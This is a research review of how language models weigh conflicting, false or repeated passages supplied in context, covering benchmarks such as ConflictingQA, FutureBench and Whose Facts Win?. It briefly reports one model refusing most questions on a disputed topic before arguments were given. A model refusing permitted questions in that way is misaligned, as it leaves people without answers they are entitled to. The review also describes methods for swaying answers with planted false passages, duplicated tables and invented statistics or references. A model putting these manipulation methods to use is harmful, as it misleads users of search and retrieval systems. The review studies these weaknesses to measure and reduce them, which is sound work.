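*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) varied how many of three supplied passages were false. Without any passages, GPT-4o correctly answered 74 of the 100 TruthfulQA questions used in the test, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 49. The true passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the false ones under instructions to sound confident and encyclopedic and to differ from the truth in a "subtle but meaningful way". When answering, both models were told to choose the most reliable information if there was a conflict.

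The table gives the share of previously correct answers that each model lost.

| Passages supplied | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Three true | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Two true, one false | 41.9% | 47.9% |
| One true, two false | 45.9% | 58.3% |
| Three false | 56.8% | 56.3% |

Both models lost more than half of their correct answers when all the passages were false, but they also lost about four in ten when all the passages were supposedly true. The loss with false passages was 19 percentage points larger for GPT-4o and 15 points larger for Llama. The smaller differences in the table mean little, because four points for GPT-4o is only three answers.

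The losses with true passages probably reflect poor retrieval. Software picked the Wikipedia paragraphs by matching words and cut them to their first three or four sentences, so some may not have contained the answer. Yigit-Sert also counted a reply as an error whenever it failed to state the correct fact, even if it didn't repeat a falsehood.

Yigit-Sert also rated the wording of every wrong answer in the study by hand, from 0 for hedged to 2 for definite. GPT-4o's average was 1.6 points higher with three false passages than with three true ones. On a two-point scale, a gap that large means that most of the errors with true passages were hedged and most of those with false passages were definite. The false text therefore probably turned some vague replies into confident wrong ones. The 19-point difference doesn't include these changes because it counts both kinds of reply as errors.

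The examples only partly fit the earlier finding about plausibility. A model changed its answer for the number of neurons in the human brain from 86 billion to 97 billion, a fairly small difference. It kept its answer that Harvard is older than Newton's laws of motion. But after reading three false passages, it also answered that a pen is more useful than a sword in a physical fight, which few readers would find plausible.

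Extra documents can also reduce the influence of a false one. When Wu and colleagues added four pages on similar subjects to the altered page, GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong value fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude Opus's from 28.7% to 23.7%. When the page was unaltered, the added text lowered Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%, and GPT-4o's by only about two points.

### The same questions in ten languages

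Nearly all of this work used English. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in ten languages on 898 PopQA and 1,000 StrategyQA questions selected from the dataset of Xie and colleagues. The part closest to the original experiment paired each question with a single contradicting passage in the same language.

Their main measure is the stubborn rate:

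stubborn rate = correct answers kept after a false passage / correct answers given without a passage

Despite the name, a high value is good, because it counts only cases in which the model was right and the passage wrong. The companion measure, the persuasion rate, is the share of wrong answers that a true passage corrects. Here are the stubborn rates in English, Chinese and Swahili, in per cent:

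| Model | PopQA, English | PopQA, Chinese | PopQA, Swahili | StrategyQA, English | StrategyQA, Chinese | StrategyQA, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.2 | 13.3 | 11.0 | 39.3 | 34.3 | 34.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.2 | 12.8 | 10.7 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.3 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 26.1 | 17.3 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.1 | 18.6 | 10.5 | 34.4 | 34.8 | 26.9 |
| Qwen3-80B | 17.8 | 15.4 | 9.6 | 51.4 | 49.6 | 33.7 |
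| Aya-Expanse-8B | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 12.8 | 31.9 |

On PopQA, the models kept only about 13% of their correct answers, averaged over all ten languages, and corrected about 81% of their wrong ones. The average share of correct answers kept (the stubborn rate) ranged from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese, so the models abandoned most of their correct answers in every language.

These low rates partly reflect the test setup. The researchers told the models to answer "based on the provided Context" and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that some of them can do before answering. A model with more freedom to use its own knowledge, or more opportunity to work through the conflict, might have kept more of its answers.

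Models answered far fewer questions correctly in some languages than in others, but their correct answers in those languages were not necessarily easier to change. GPT-4o-mini answered 52.7% of the PopQA questions correctly in English and 26.1% in Bengali, yet its stubborn rate was slightly higher in Bengali, at 13.3%. The questions it answered correctly in Bengali may have been about more famous facts, which would make the two groups of questions hard to compare.

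On StrategyQA, the average stubborn rate was about 28%. Zhao and colleagues concluded that models are more likely to keep answers they reach by reasoning. But lucky guesses on true-or-false questions could explain at least some of the difference, as with Vicuna-7B in the test by Xie and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B had a stubborn rate of 47.2% in Icelandic, the highest of its ten languages. That high rate was probably just noise, because the model scored only 47.0% in Icelandic without a passage, no better than guessing, and true passages corrected fewer of its errors there than in any other language.

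Qwen3-80B is a better candidate for real resistance. It scored 70.2% in English without a passage and kept 51.4% of its correct answers when given one, while Gemini 2.5 Flash kept only 21.0%. But Qwen3-80B also accepted fewer corrections than Gemini 2.5 Flash (73.8% vs. 91.7%).

### Newer models and recent events

The most recent large test of written false passages, *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), includes GPT-5.1. It uses 3,629 questions about dated news events. Half of the events took place between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates at which their training data end), and half between November 2024 and April 2026, after the cutoffs. Lai and Huang first asked every question without a passage, and the models correctly answered at most 10% of those about the later events.

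For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true and a false passage of matching length in the style of a news report. Automated checks confirmed that the false passage never contained the right answer, which removed one possible reminder of that answer. Under the basic prompt, the models could use both the passage and their own knowledge, and were to give the answer they believed correct if the two conflicted.

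| Model | False answers adopted, earlier events | False answers adopted, later events | Correct with a true passage, earlier events | Correct with a true passage, later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
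| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Not tested | 71.6% | Not tested | 71.6% |

For events within their training period, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini adopted at most about half as many false answers as the other models. GPT-5.1 also answered more questions correctly to begin with, 78% compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, but that doesn't explain the whole difference. The published figures imply that DeepSeek-V3 adopted the false answer on about 63% of the questions it had answered correctly, and Llama 4 Maverick on about 70%. The corresponding rate for GPT-5.1 must be between 30% and 55%, probably towards the lower end, since models usually adopt more false answers on questions they can't already answer correctly.

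That advantage disappeared on later events. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers and gave the right answer with 86.9% of the true passages, so it accepted false and true passages at similar rates. When a model has no memory of an event, following a plausible news report is often reasonable. The models could have declined to answer, but they would also have rejected many true reports.

On the earlier events, a prompt that asked for more scrutiny made the models adopt false passages more often. It told them to check whether the passage was reliable and then either answer from it or decline to answer. This ruled out answering from memory, and a well-written false report could pass the check. GPT-5.1's adoption rate rose from 42.7% to 74.8%, and o4-mini's from 33.9% to 87.0%. Under the basic prompt, o4-mini kept its correct answer about whom Joe Biden had nominated as health secretary in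 December 2020, but under the new one it named Julian Castro, as the false passage did. With true passages, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

Whether acceptance has fallen since 2023 therefore depends on the question. On the same set of known events, GPT-5.1 and o4-mini resisted false passages better than the other models, but they still adopted many. On events that happened after the models were trained, five of the six models adopted at least 80% of the false answers. These rates cannot be compared directly with those from 2023 or 2024 because the questions, passages and prompts all changed.

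There is little evidence on even newer models. Jeripity Venkata's tests of GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 used bare false sentences, not full passages. There seems to be no published test comparable to Lai and Huang's on the leading models of autumn 2026.

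## 2024: relevance to the question outweighs style and references

Web searches often return pages that disagree, so a model that has to give a single answer can agree with only some of them. Wan and colleagues studied which features of a page's text determine whether the model's answer agrees with it. They built a dataset called ConflictingQA, which pairs contentious yes-or-no questions with real web pages on both sides, and tested GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open models (LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna and WizardLM).

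### Pages on both sides

GPT-4 wrote the questions. The researchers gave it one topic at a time, from oncology to folklore, and asked for trivia-style questions that different sources would answer in opposite ways. The questions include "Are electric cars really green?" and "Do older people need less sleep?" At least one, "Are humans fundamentally good or evil?", can't be answered yes or no.

The search query doesn't reveal which side a page takes, because a search for "aspartame is safe" also returns pages arguing that it is dangerous. Wan and his co-authors therefore asked Claude Instant and GPT-4 which answer each page supported. They kept a page only if the two models agreed, and dropped pages that were irrelevant to the question. From each remaining page they took the 512-token window that best matched the question, and discarded the page if that window scored below a fixed relevance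 threshold.

As a final check, the researchers had the model they were about to test read each paragraph next to a second "website" that contained only the words "This website has no text". If the model's answer differed from the paragraph's label, they removed the paragraph, so the final set varied from model to model. For LLaMA-2 Chat, the set contained 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs, which averaged 365 words.

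In the test, the model read one paragraph supporting "Yes" and one supporting "No", and could reply only "Yes" or "No". The researchers ran every pair in both orders, because the order of passages can affect a model's choice.

### Win-rate

Each paragraph received a win-rate, the share of pairings with opposing paragraphs in which the model sided with it. For a paragraph that answers "Yes":

win-rate = pairings in which the model answers "Yes" / all pairings with "No" paragraphs

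For example, an invented paragraph might argue that electric cars are green. Placing it before and after each of five opposing paragraphs gives ten pairings. If the model answers "Yes" in seven of them, the paragraph's win-rate is 70%. If a sentence naming the question is then added at the top, nothing else changes, and the model answers "Yes" in nine pairings, the win-rate rises to 90%.

A model that always chose the first paragraph would give every paragraph a win-rate of exactly 50%, so position alone can't make one paragraph look more convincing than another. But the win-rate of a single paragraph is imprecise. In the invented example, one changed answer moves it by ten points, and real paragraphs did not have many more opponents. The researchers required at least five opponents per paragraph. For LLaMA-2 Chat, only 912 paragraphs met this requirement, with an average of 6.54 opponents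 each. A win-rate also depends on the quality of the opponents, since a mediocre paragraph scores well against worse ones.

### What the winning paragraphs had in common

Wan and his co-authors first left the paragraphs as they were and compared six of their properties with their win-rates.

| Property | How the researchers measured it | Relation to win-rate |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Flesch-Kincaid formula, from sentence length and syllables per word | None in any model |
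| Vocabulary | Number of distinct words | None in any model |
| Sentiment | Another model's estimate of how positive the text is | Small, and different from model to model |
| Perplexity | How hard the text is for GPT-2, an older model, to predict | Small; LLaMA-2 Chat slightly favoured predictable text |
| Word overlap | Longest run of words shared with the question | Positive but fairly weak |
| Embedding similarity | The relevance score that the search step also used | Strongly positive, except in GPT-4 |

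The study has too few GPT-4 samples to show that better models rely less on relevance. GPT-4 was the strongest model tested, but its set held only 38 samples, compared with 242 for LLaMA-2 Chat and more than 300 for each of the others. If the true correlation were a moderate 0.3, a test on 38 samples would fail to detect it more often than not.

For the other models, the correlation appeared even though the researchers had already removed every page with a low relevance score. Among the remaining paragraphs, which were all on topic, the ones that matched the question most closely still won more often. Hagström and colleagues found no comparable pattern in real web passages, where word overlap predicted little. However, they gave their two small models one passage at a time, and differences in relevance may matter more when a model sees two competing passages.

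Relevance may not have caused the wins, though. A paragraph that closely matches a question probably also tends to answer it more directly, which would give a careful reader good reason to prefer it. To separate the two, the researchers had to change a text's relevance without changing its evidence.

### Ten edits and "Thanks for reading!"

The researchers made ten edits to the "Yes" paragraphs, mostly by giving Claude Instant an instruction. Four were meant to raise relevance. The other six changed style or content, and several of them added credibility markers, features that people take as signs of reliability, such as references or a neutral tone. As a control, the researchers added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph to measure how much a trivial change moves the win-rate.

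They also measured the longest run of words that each edited paragraph shared with the question:

| Edit | Aim | Average shared run, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentence that names the question | Relevance | 6.89 |
| Rewrite centred on the question | Relevance | 5.08 |
| One new sentence that makes the answer obvious | Relevance | 3.64 |
| New sentences with keywords from the question | Relevance | 2.47 |
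| Six new sentences on the general topic | Style | 2.46 |
| Name and phone number of a fake author | Style | 2.41 |
| Scientific references | Style | 2.38 |
| More confident wording | Style | 2.17 |
| More objective wording | Style | 2.15 |
| More technical wording | Style | 1.97 |

The relevance edits raised win-rates well above the control, while the style edits tended to make no difference or lower them. Even opening a passage with "The following text is about the question", followed by the question itself, raised win-rates substantially, although this adds no evidence and takes no side.

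That sentence is the clearest test of relevance in the set. Some of the other relevance edits also made the paragraph's position clearer. For the question of whether making a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds, the "one new sentence" edit could state that it does. Claude Instant's instructions for the rewrite also included emphasising the sentences that answered the question. A model that responded to these edits may have been responding to a plainer answer rather than to greater relevance.

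For one of the style edits, Claude Instant added six sentences of information and was told that they must not influence the answer. For example, it added a line about camouflage to an article about praying mantises. A person would have had no reason to change their answer either, so this edit can't show that models undervalue information.

The rewrites for tone sometimes changed the claim. One original passage called landline telephones "probably more secure than a cell phone" and advised readers to use one to verify strange requests. The objective version says landlines "may offer more secure communication" and omits the advice. The paragraphs with a fake author's details kept their original text, and they shared longer runs of words with the question than the three rewrites for tone did. Lower relevance could therefore explain some of the rewrites' poor results.

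The added references are better evidence that models overlook credibility markers, because this edit barely changed the overlap. But Claude Instant had only the paragraph to work from, so it presumably invented the references or left them vague, and the result may not hold for genuine ones. The researchers also edited only the "Yes" paragraphs, so any edit that made models more likely to say "Yes", for whatever reason, would have seemed to make the paragraphs more convincing.

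### Human readers and the models' own ratings

Wan and his co-authors concluded that models weigh evidence differently from people. For how people judge evidence, they relied on earlier research, such as a 2003 study by B. J. Fogg and others in which more than 2,500 participants evaluated websites. They did not ask people to choose between the same pairs of paragraphs. Visitors to a website can see its design and who runs it, but the models saw neither. People who had to answer "Yes" or "No" from only two plain paragraphs might also have favoured the more direct one.

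The prompt didn't include an instruction to consider reliability either. Some later prompts do, including one in *ConflictScore* (2026) with instructions to look for contradictions between documents and choose the most reliable answer. References might influence models more with such an instruction.

In a separate test, the researchers showed models one paragraph at a time and asked them directly to rate the credibility of its source from one to five. The prompt included an example of a "one" and a "five" from a dataset of human judgements, because without these examples the models gave mostly high ratings. The researchers then averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave to each.

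These ratings barely predicted which paragraphs won. The two tasks differ, since the rating prompt mentioned neither the question nor an opposing page. A health agency's page that hardly touches on the question can deserve a five and still lose to a page that answers it. Even so, the result is a warning to developers who might use a model's ratings to screen pages, because a low-rated page can still determine the answer.

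Zahraei, Wang and colleagues give another reason to distrust such ratings in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*. They asked models to judge only the rhetoric of persuasive texts, and the models scored a bare assertion that agreed with their trained beliefs higher than a well-made argument against those beliefs.

### How references can make a page more visible

Adding references had the opposite effect in *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers wanted to help website owners appear more prominently in AI search answers, a practice they named generative engine optimization. They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 1,000 test queries, with citations, from the top five Google results. A language model then edited one of the five pages, and the researchers measured how that page's share of the answer changed.

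Their main measure counts the words in every sentence that cites the page. Words in later sentences count for less, on the assumption that fewer people read that far. If a sentence cites several pages, the researchers split its words equally among them. They then scale the results so that the five pages' shares add up to 100%.

| Edit | Average share of the answer |
|---|---|
| None | 19.3% |
| Quotations | 27.2% |
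| Statistics | 25.2% |
| More fluent wording | 24.7% |
| References | 24.6% |
| Technical terms | 22.7% |
| Simpler wording | 22.0% |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3% |
| Unusual words | 20.5% |
| Keywords from the query | 17.7% |

Adding references raised a page's share of the answer by about 27% of its starting value, and adding keywords reduced it by 8%. In the later study, references didn't help and relevance edits did, but that study measured whether the answer agreed with a page, not how much of the answer came from it. For example, a 100-word answer to whether aspartame causes cancer might spend 60 words on one page's finding of a higher risk, with its figures, and then 40 words citing regulators and concluding that the sweetener is safe. The first page would have the larger share but lose under the win-rate, because the answer is "No".

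A model can report a statistic or quotation in its answer even if it doesn't change the conclusion, while extra keywords give it nothing to report. When the model can reply only "Yes" or "No", a page can gain only by changing the answer. The two studies roughly agree on tone, since Aggarwal and his co-authors found no significant gain from authoritative wording.

Their second measure, GPT-3.5's score for how much each answer relied on the page, complicates this explanation a little. The score rose from 19.3 to 22.5 when the page had references, which suggests that references can increase a page's influence as well as the space it takes up. But the judge was the same kind of model that wrote the answers, and the researchers had to rescale its scores because they were poorly calibrated.

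The added material did not have to be true. One edit credited a claim about Swiss chocolate consumption to "The International Chocolate Consumption Research Group", and the page's visibility rose by 132.4%. Another inserted "a staggering 70% increase" in the use of robots over the last decade, and visibility rose by 65.5%. In *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, Martinez (2026) lists the lack of a strong check on truth among the experiment's main limitations.

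Martinez also points out that the pages were already in the model's context, so the experiment doesn't show that references help a search engine find a page. The gains also came with losses for other pages. When the researchers added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115.1% and the top page lost 30.3%.

More recent tests have not reliably reproduced the gains. *Think Before Writing* (2026) tried edits of this kind on three newer systems, and none of the edits consistently made pages more visible. On Qwen-plus, visibility fell from 5.20% without edits to between 2.75% and 3.72% with them. The paper promotes a rival method, and its much lower starting value suggests that the set-up differed from the original, so this is not an exact replication. But Martinez reached a similar conclusion in his survey of the wider literature. He found that relevance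 to the topic and position in the context were the most reproducible ways to gain visibility, and that general writing tips transferred poorly. Some rewrites intended to win citations made a page harder to retrieve.

### Disputed questions and false claims

The finding about relevance therefore has some support from later work, but the ConflictingQA experiment is weak evidence about deception. Its questions are open to dispute, and the two paragraphs in a pair often don't contradict each other. One page on whether coral snakes live in Africa described Old World species, which do, and another described a range in the southern United States. The two paragraphs on whether artificial sweeteners are safe for diabetics discussed different sweeteners. The answer about the Florida panther's risk of extinction depended on when the author wrote. A model that picked the more relevant page in these cases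 wasn't necessarily accepting anything false.

*DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) reused 162 of Wan's questions in a benchmark that sorts conflicts between pages by cause. Some questions have several valid answers, some divide experts, and others have conflicting answers because one page is out of date. Only some of these conflicts require choosing a side, but Wan's test required a "Yes" or "No" every time. Later experiments included the publishers' names, which his team had left out, and showed that the names affected the results.

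Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MillStone*, object to the wording of the questions. Models tend to agree with a view that a prompt implies, so a slanted question can push the answer one way whatever the passages contain. This is a fair criticism of any single win-rate, but it applies less to the comparison of edits, because the question stayed the same before and after each edit. A strong slant could still hide an edit's effect, for instance if a model already answered "Yes" almost every time.

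Their own benchmark uses neutral wording and tests nine newer models, including Claude Opus 4 and Grok 3, on 107 controversial issues from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. A model answers each question with no arguments in its context, arguments for one side only, three for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both sides. People wrote all the arguments, which appear in random order.

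All nine models changed position on many issues. Grok 3 was the easiest to persuade, with a score 39.2% above the median. The arguments that persuaded one model generally persuaded the others, except Gemini 2.0 Flash. Supplying arguments also affected whether a model answered. Claude Opus 4 refused 83.3% of questions about gun control when given no arguments, but far fewer when given some, even balanced ones.

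The arguments didn't always work as intended. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and issue, the model gave the same answer at least 95% of the time before reading any arguments. Every model tested on the full set had issues on which even one-sided arguments didn't shift its answers. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against it.

*MillStone* shows that the models of 2023 weren't the only ones open to supplied text on disputed questions. It didn't vary relevance or references, though, so it doesn't show what made an argument effective. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of Wan's ten edits on models from 2025 or 2026.

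### Wikipedia against a passage written by a model

*Blinded by Generated Contexts* used factual questions, so the researchers could tell when a model had chosen the wrong answer. For each question, they paired a Wikipedia passage found by search with a background passage written by a language model. They kept a question only if each passage on its own led the model to an answer stated in that passage, and exactly one of the two answers was correct. They didn't ask for false text, so the errors in the generated passages were the model's own.

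The two passages were almost equal in length and appeared in random order. In this table, the same model wrote the passage and answered the question. The figures are the percentages of correct answers on Natural Questions.

| Model | Only the written passage was correct | Only the Wikipedia passage was correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.3 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 91.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 90.2 | 18.6 |
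| Llama 2 7B | 70.8 | 21.5 |

The models mostly followed the written passage whether it was right or wrong. Across both groups of questions, GPT-4 answered about 61.5% correctly. It would have scored 59.5% by following the written passage every time, so its ability to tell right passages from wrong ones added only about two points.

The models might have preferred these passages because the passages matched the models' memory. To test this, the researchers selected questions on which the two passages and the model's memory gave three different answers. GPT-3.5 still gave the answer from the model-written passage 67.8% of the time, compared with 12.9% for the answer from Wikipedia and 0.9% for the answer from its memory. Models also favoured passages that other models had written, though usually less strongly than their own.

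Relevance again seems to be part of the explanation. The preference was stronger when the written passage resembled the question much more closely than the Wikipedia passage did. This is only a correlation, and the researchers found it difficult to have models write passages that answered the question without resembling it. Wan's edits varied relevance directly, which makes a causal explanation more plausible, although he used different models and disputed questions.

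The other factor was completeness, because a retrieved passage can break off before its explanation is finished. To reproduce this, the researchers had a model write longer passages and cut them to the same length. They matched the passages for length and similarity to the question, and counted only answers that came from either the retrieved or the model-written passage. Their figures imply that Llama 2 13B gave the model-written passage's answer in 80% of these cases when that passage was complete and 61% when it was cut. For GPT-3.5, the share fell from 88% to 74%. Cutting at the end of a sentence instead of in the middle made almost no difference, so the drop came from leaving the explanation unfinished. On TriviaQA, cutting the passage had a similar effect on Llama but hardly any on GPT-3.5.

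The preference barely changed when the researchers replaced the retrieved text with Wikipedia passages that people had selected as containing the answer. Llama 2 7B still favoured the machine-written passage about 73% of the time, compared with 75% before. A model doesn't need to recognise machine-written prose to show this preference, so a person who wrote a short, self-contained answer to the exact question, whether true or false, would presumably gain much of the same advantage.

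## 2025 and 2026: named sources matter, and repetition can outweigh them

Wan and colleagues had removed web addresses and page headings from their passages, so their results couldn't show whether a publisher's name affects a model's answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested the effect of source names separately from that of the writing. They gave 13 open-weight models pairs of records that disagreed on one fact, attributed the two records to different sources, and measured how much the names changed the models' answers. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and had between 3 and 72 billion weights.

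### Two records of the same person

Everything in the records is fictional, so the models had no memory of a right answer. The researchers took 373 invented people, places, products and other entities from an existing dataset and changed one detail at a time. They shifted most numbers by up to 20% and had a language model suggest alternatives for details such as a profession. One researcher checked every alternative by hand. This produced 7,440 conflicting pairs. In one pair, the records give different birth dates for a business owner called Sarah Kim, 15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987.

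Both records are tables with the same rows, so models couldn't prefer one for being better written or more relevant to the question. When the tables had no sources, models chose the altered values about as often as the originals (49 to 54% of the time).

The sources are invented too. They include government agencies such as the "Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights", newspapers with typical American titles and fictional locations, random usernames, and private individuals with common American names. With real outlets, models' other preferences would have affected the results. For example, according to Schuster and his co-authors' literature review, Dai and others (2025) found that political bias strongly influenced which news articles models cited.

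Each model had to choose between answers A and B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each letter and scaled the two to add up to 1. They showed every pair of tables in both orders, because many models favoured one position, either first or second.

### Source preference

Source preference is the change in an answer's probability once the sources are named:

source preference = P(A, sources named) − P(A, no sources named)

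Suppose a model gives the 1986 birth date a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source. The researchers then attribute the table with that date to the civil registry and the other to a social media user, and the probability rises to 0.65. The source preference is the difference, 15 percentage points in favour of the registry. If the probability had fallen to 0.40, the preference would be −10 points, in favour of the user.

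The measure describes how far a model shifts, not which date it finally chooses. A model that moved from 0.20 to 0.35 would also show a 15-point preference for the registry, but it would still choose the user's date. The experiment shows which sources move a model, but because the people are fictional and neither date is true, it can't show whether those sources move the model towards the truth.

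### Government agencies, newspapers and individuals

All 13 models preferred a table with any type of source to one marked "No source available". When both tables had sources, 11 of the 13 preferred tables from government agencies and newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. A voting method that combined the models' rankings put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last.

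This order held when the researchers reworded the instruction or changed the answer letters to numbers, but the strength of the preferences was less stable. In one version, they removed all mention of sources from the instruction and left the unattributed table without any note. Naming an agency or newspaper then had a weaker effect, and naming an individual had mixed effects.

Models also favoured more popular sources, preferring newspapers with a circulation of at least 25,000 over those with at most 5,000, and social media users with at least 1,000 followers over those with fewer than 100. To check whether the larger numbers alone explained this, the researchers relabelled the circulation figures as article IDs, and the preference disappeared.

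Demographic details had a weak effect. Most models slightly preferred women to men, older people to younger ones, people with academic titles to those without, and newspapers from the same place as the subject of the record. The researchers cite evidence that human readers, in contrast, tend to find men more credible than women.

Forcing a choice could have created preferences that a model would not otherwise show, so the researchers added a third option, "Can't be answered". This is the sensible answer when neither table is attributed to a source. But eight of the 13 models gave it an average probability below 10%, and only Qwen2.5 32B exceeded 50%, at 59.4%. Naming the sources made little difference to how likely most models were to abstain. The order of preference also stayed the same in 11 models.

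The researchers then asked the models directly which of two named sources was more credible, without showing any records. They made 15 such comparisons with each model, or 195 overall. In 139 of them, the model stated the same preference it had shown in the earlier test, but significantly more strongly. In 38, it stated the opposite preference. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, favoured younger people over older ones when choosing between records, but named older people as more credible when asked. Developers who relied on a model's stated trust in a source would therefore sometimes mispredict its behaviour. This fits Wan's finding that credibility ratings barely predicted which paragraphs won.

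### The same table twice

A false claim often appears on several websites. Models may follow it because several sources agree or because the text is repeated. Schuster and colleagues separated these two explanations in three steps. In each step, a government agency gave one value and social media users gave another.

They first added a second social media user with an identical table, which adds both a source and repeated text. Next, they named both users in the heading of a single table, which adds only a source. Finally, they showed the table twice under the same user's name, which adds only repeated text.

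| Evidence against the government's value | Distinct users | Copies of the table | Average change in source preference | Side preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users named above one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | Social media |

In the invented example, a change of 30 points would lower the probability of the registry's date from 0.65 to 0.35, and the model would choose the user's date instead.

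A second copy of one user's table had almost as much effect as a second user with a separate table. Following two independent sources over one can be reasonable, even if the one is a government agency, but a copy adds no evidence. Models also usually followed a repeated table with no source over a single table with a source. Repetition had an even stronger effect when neither table had a source, so naming sources did weaken it somewhat.

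A second name in a heading takes up a few words, while a second table takes up many lines, so the model may have missed the extra name. This could explain part of its weak response to real agreement, but not its strong response to an exact copy.

Exact copies are also easy for software to find and delete. On the web, the same claim usually reappears in different words, which this experiment didn't test. The closest evidence comes from the 2023 pollution experiment, but its ten paraphrases may have done so much damage partly because they were easy to retrieve. In the newer experiment, the tables were already in the context, so repetition must have affected how the model chose its answer.

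### Training a model to discount repetition

The researchers told models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This instruction reduced the effect of repetition, but usually not enough for a model to keep its original order of preference.

They had more success with further training, which they tried on Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models. They kept an unchanged copy of the model and trained a second copy to give the same answers whether or not a table was repeated. The training minimized this quantity:

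L = 0.2 × D(original, once; trained, once) + 0.8 × D(original, once; trained, repeated)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they match. "Once" means each table appears once, and "repeated" means one of the tables appears again. The first term keeps the trained copy close to the original on ordinary pairs. The second term, weighted four times as heavily, penalizes the trained copy for changing its answer when a table is repeated. A final 200 steps of training used only the first term, to preserve more of the original preferences.

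The training set had 1,500 pairs about 12 entities, with newspapers and private individuals as sources. The test used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media users as sources, neither of which appeared in the training set. The prompt also included an instruction to consider the sources' credibility, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt. They are averages over seven training runs.

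| Comparison | Effect of repetition, before | Effect of repetition, after | Preference for government, before | Preference for government, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 points | 9.6 points | 29.6 points | 21.5 points |
| Government against social media | 33.2 points | 7.2 points | 3.4 points | 9.1 points |

In the first row, which gives the paper's headline figures, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference. In the second row, the effect fell by 78.3% and the preference for government sources almost tripled. That is an improvement if government records deserve more trust than social media posts, but the aim was to keep the preference unchanged.

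In the second row, the model preferred government sources to social media by only 3.4 points before training, while repeating a table moved it 33.2 points. After training, the source preference was slightly larger than the effect of repetition.

It is unknown whether the method works on larger models or on prose that repeats a claim in other words. The method also preserves whatever preferences a model starts with, good or bad. Schuster and his co-authors don't think there is a single correct ranking of sources, because interest groups can capture institutions and an individual can be more credible than an official account.

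### Why labels worked when references did not

These results don't necessarily contradict those of Wan and his co-authors, who found that adding references or a more objective tone did not make text more convincing to models. A source label identifies who published a record, while references and tone are part of how a text is written. A model could respond to "Civil Registry" without responding to a list of citations, particularly if the citations were vague or invented.

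The experiments also differed in what else could influence the model's choice. Wan's paragraphs differed in relevance, arguments and directness, any of which could outweigh a reference. In the newer test, the two tables were identical except for one value, and no model could have learned Sarah Kim's birthday in training, so even a slight preference for one source could decide the answer. A vague page with a government label might still lose to an anonymous page that answered the question exactly. Neither study tested a label against relevance, and neither shows what a label does when the labelled text contradicts something the model learned in training.

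### Judging websites by their addresses

A model can only favour reliable sources if it can tell which they are. In *AuthorityBench*, Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) tested this by asking five models, three from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3, to rate or rank 10,000 real web domains and 22,000 basketball players, films and songs. The researchers scored each domain's authority from 0 to 9 by PageRank, Google's measure of how many links a site receives and how important the linking sites are. They scored the players, films and songs by how many language editions of Wikipedia have a page about them.

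Using only domain names, the models produced ratings whose rank correlation with PageRank was between 0.66 and 0.75 with the best method for each model, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Qwen3-32B picked the higher of two domains 99% of the time when they were more than five levels apart, but only 37% of the time when they were less than two levels apart. The second figure is worse than chance, so unless the pairs included ties, the model must be ranking authority by different criteria from PageRank.

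Adding text from the websites helped with these close pairs, raising Qwen3-32B's score to 73%. But it usually made the ratings worse when a model had to rate a whole list. Qwen3-8B's correlation, for example, fell from 0.67 to 0.29. Yao and colleagues suggest that the extra text drew the models' attention to surface features.

The models did better on players and films (correlations of 0.84 to 0.90) than on songs (0.47 to 0.53). But these scores measure fame, and a famous basketball player isn't a more reliable source than an obscure one. PageRank has a similar weakness. The researchers acknowledge that a respected specialist blog can score lower than a general news aggregator, and that some official websites score badly because few sites link to them.

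A smaller test used 120 yes-or-no questions, on topics such as medicine and current affairs, to examine whether authority ratings lead to better answers. For each question, the researchers selected ten pages from a Bing search, mixing high and low PageRank scores. The models rated the pages either by relevance to the question or by the authority of the web address alone, then answered from the top-rated page. The table compares their accuracy with what they scored when given all the pages.

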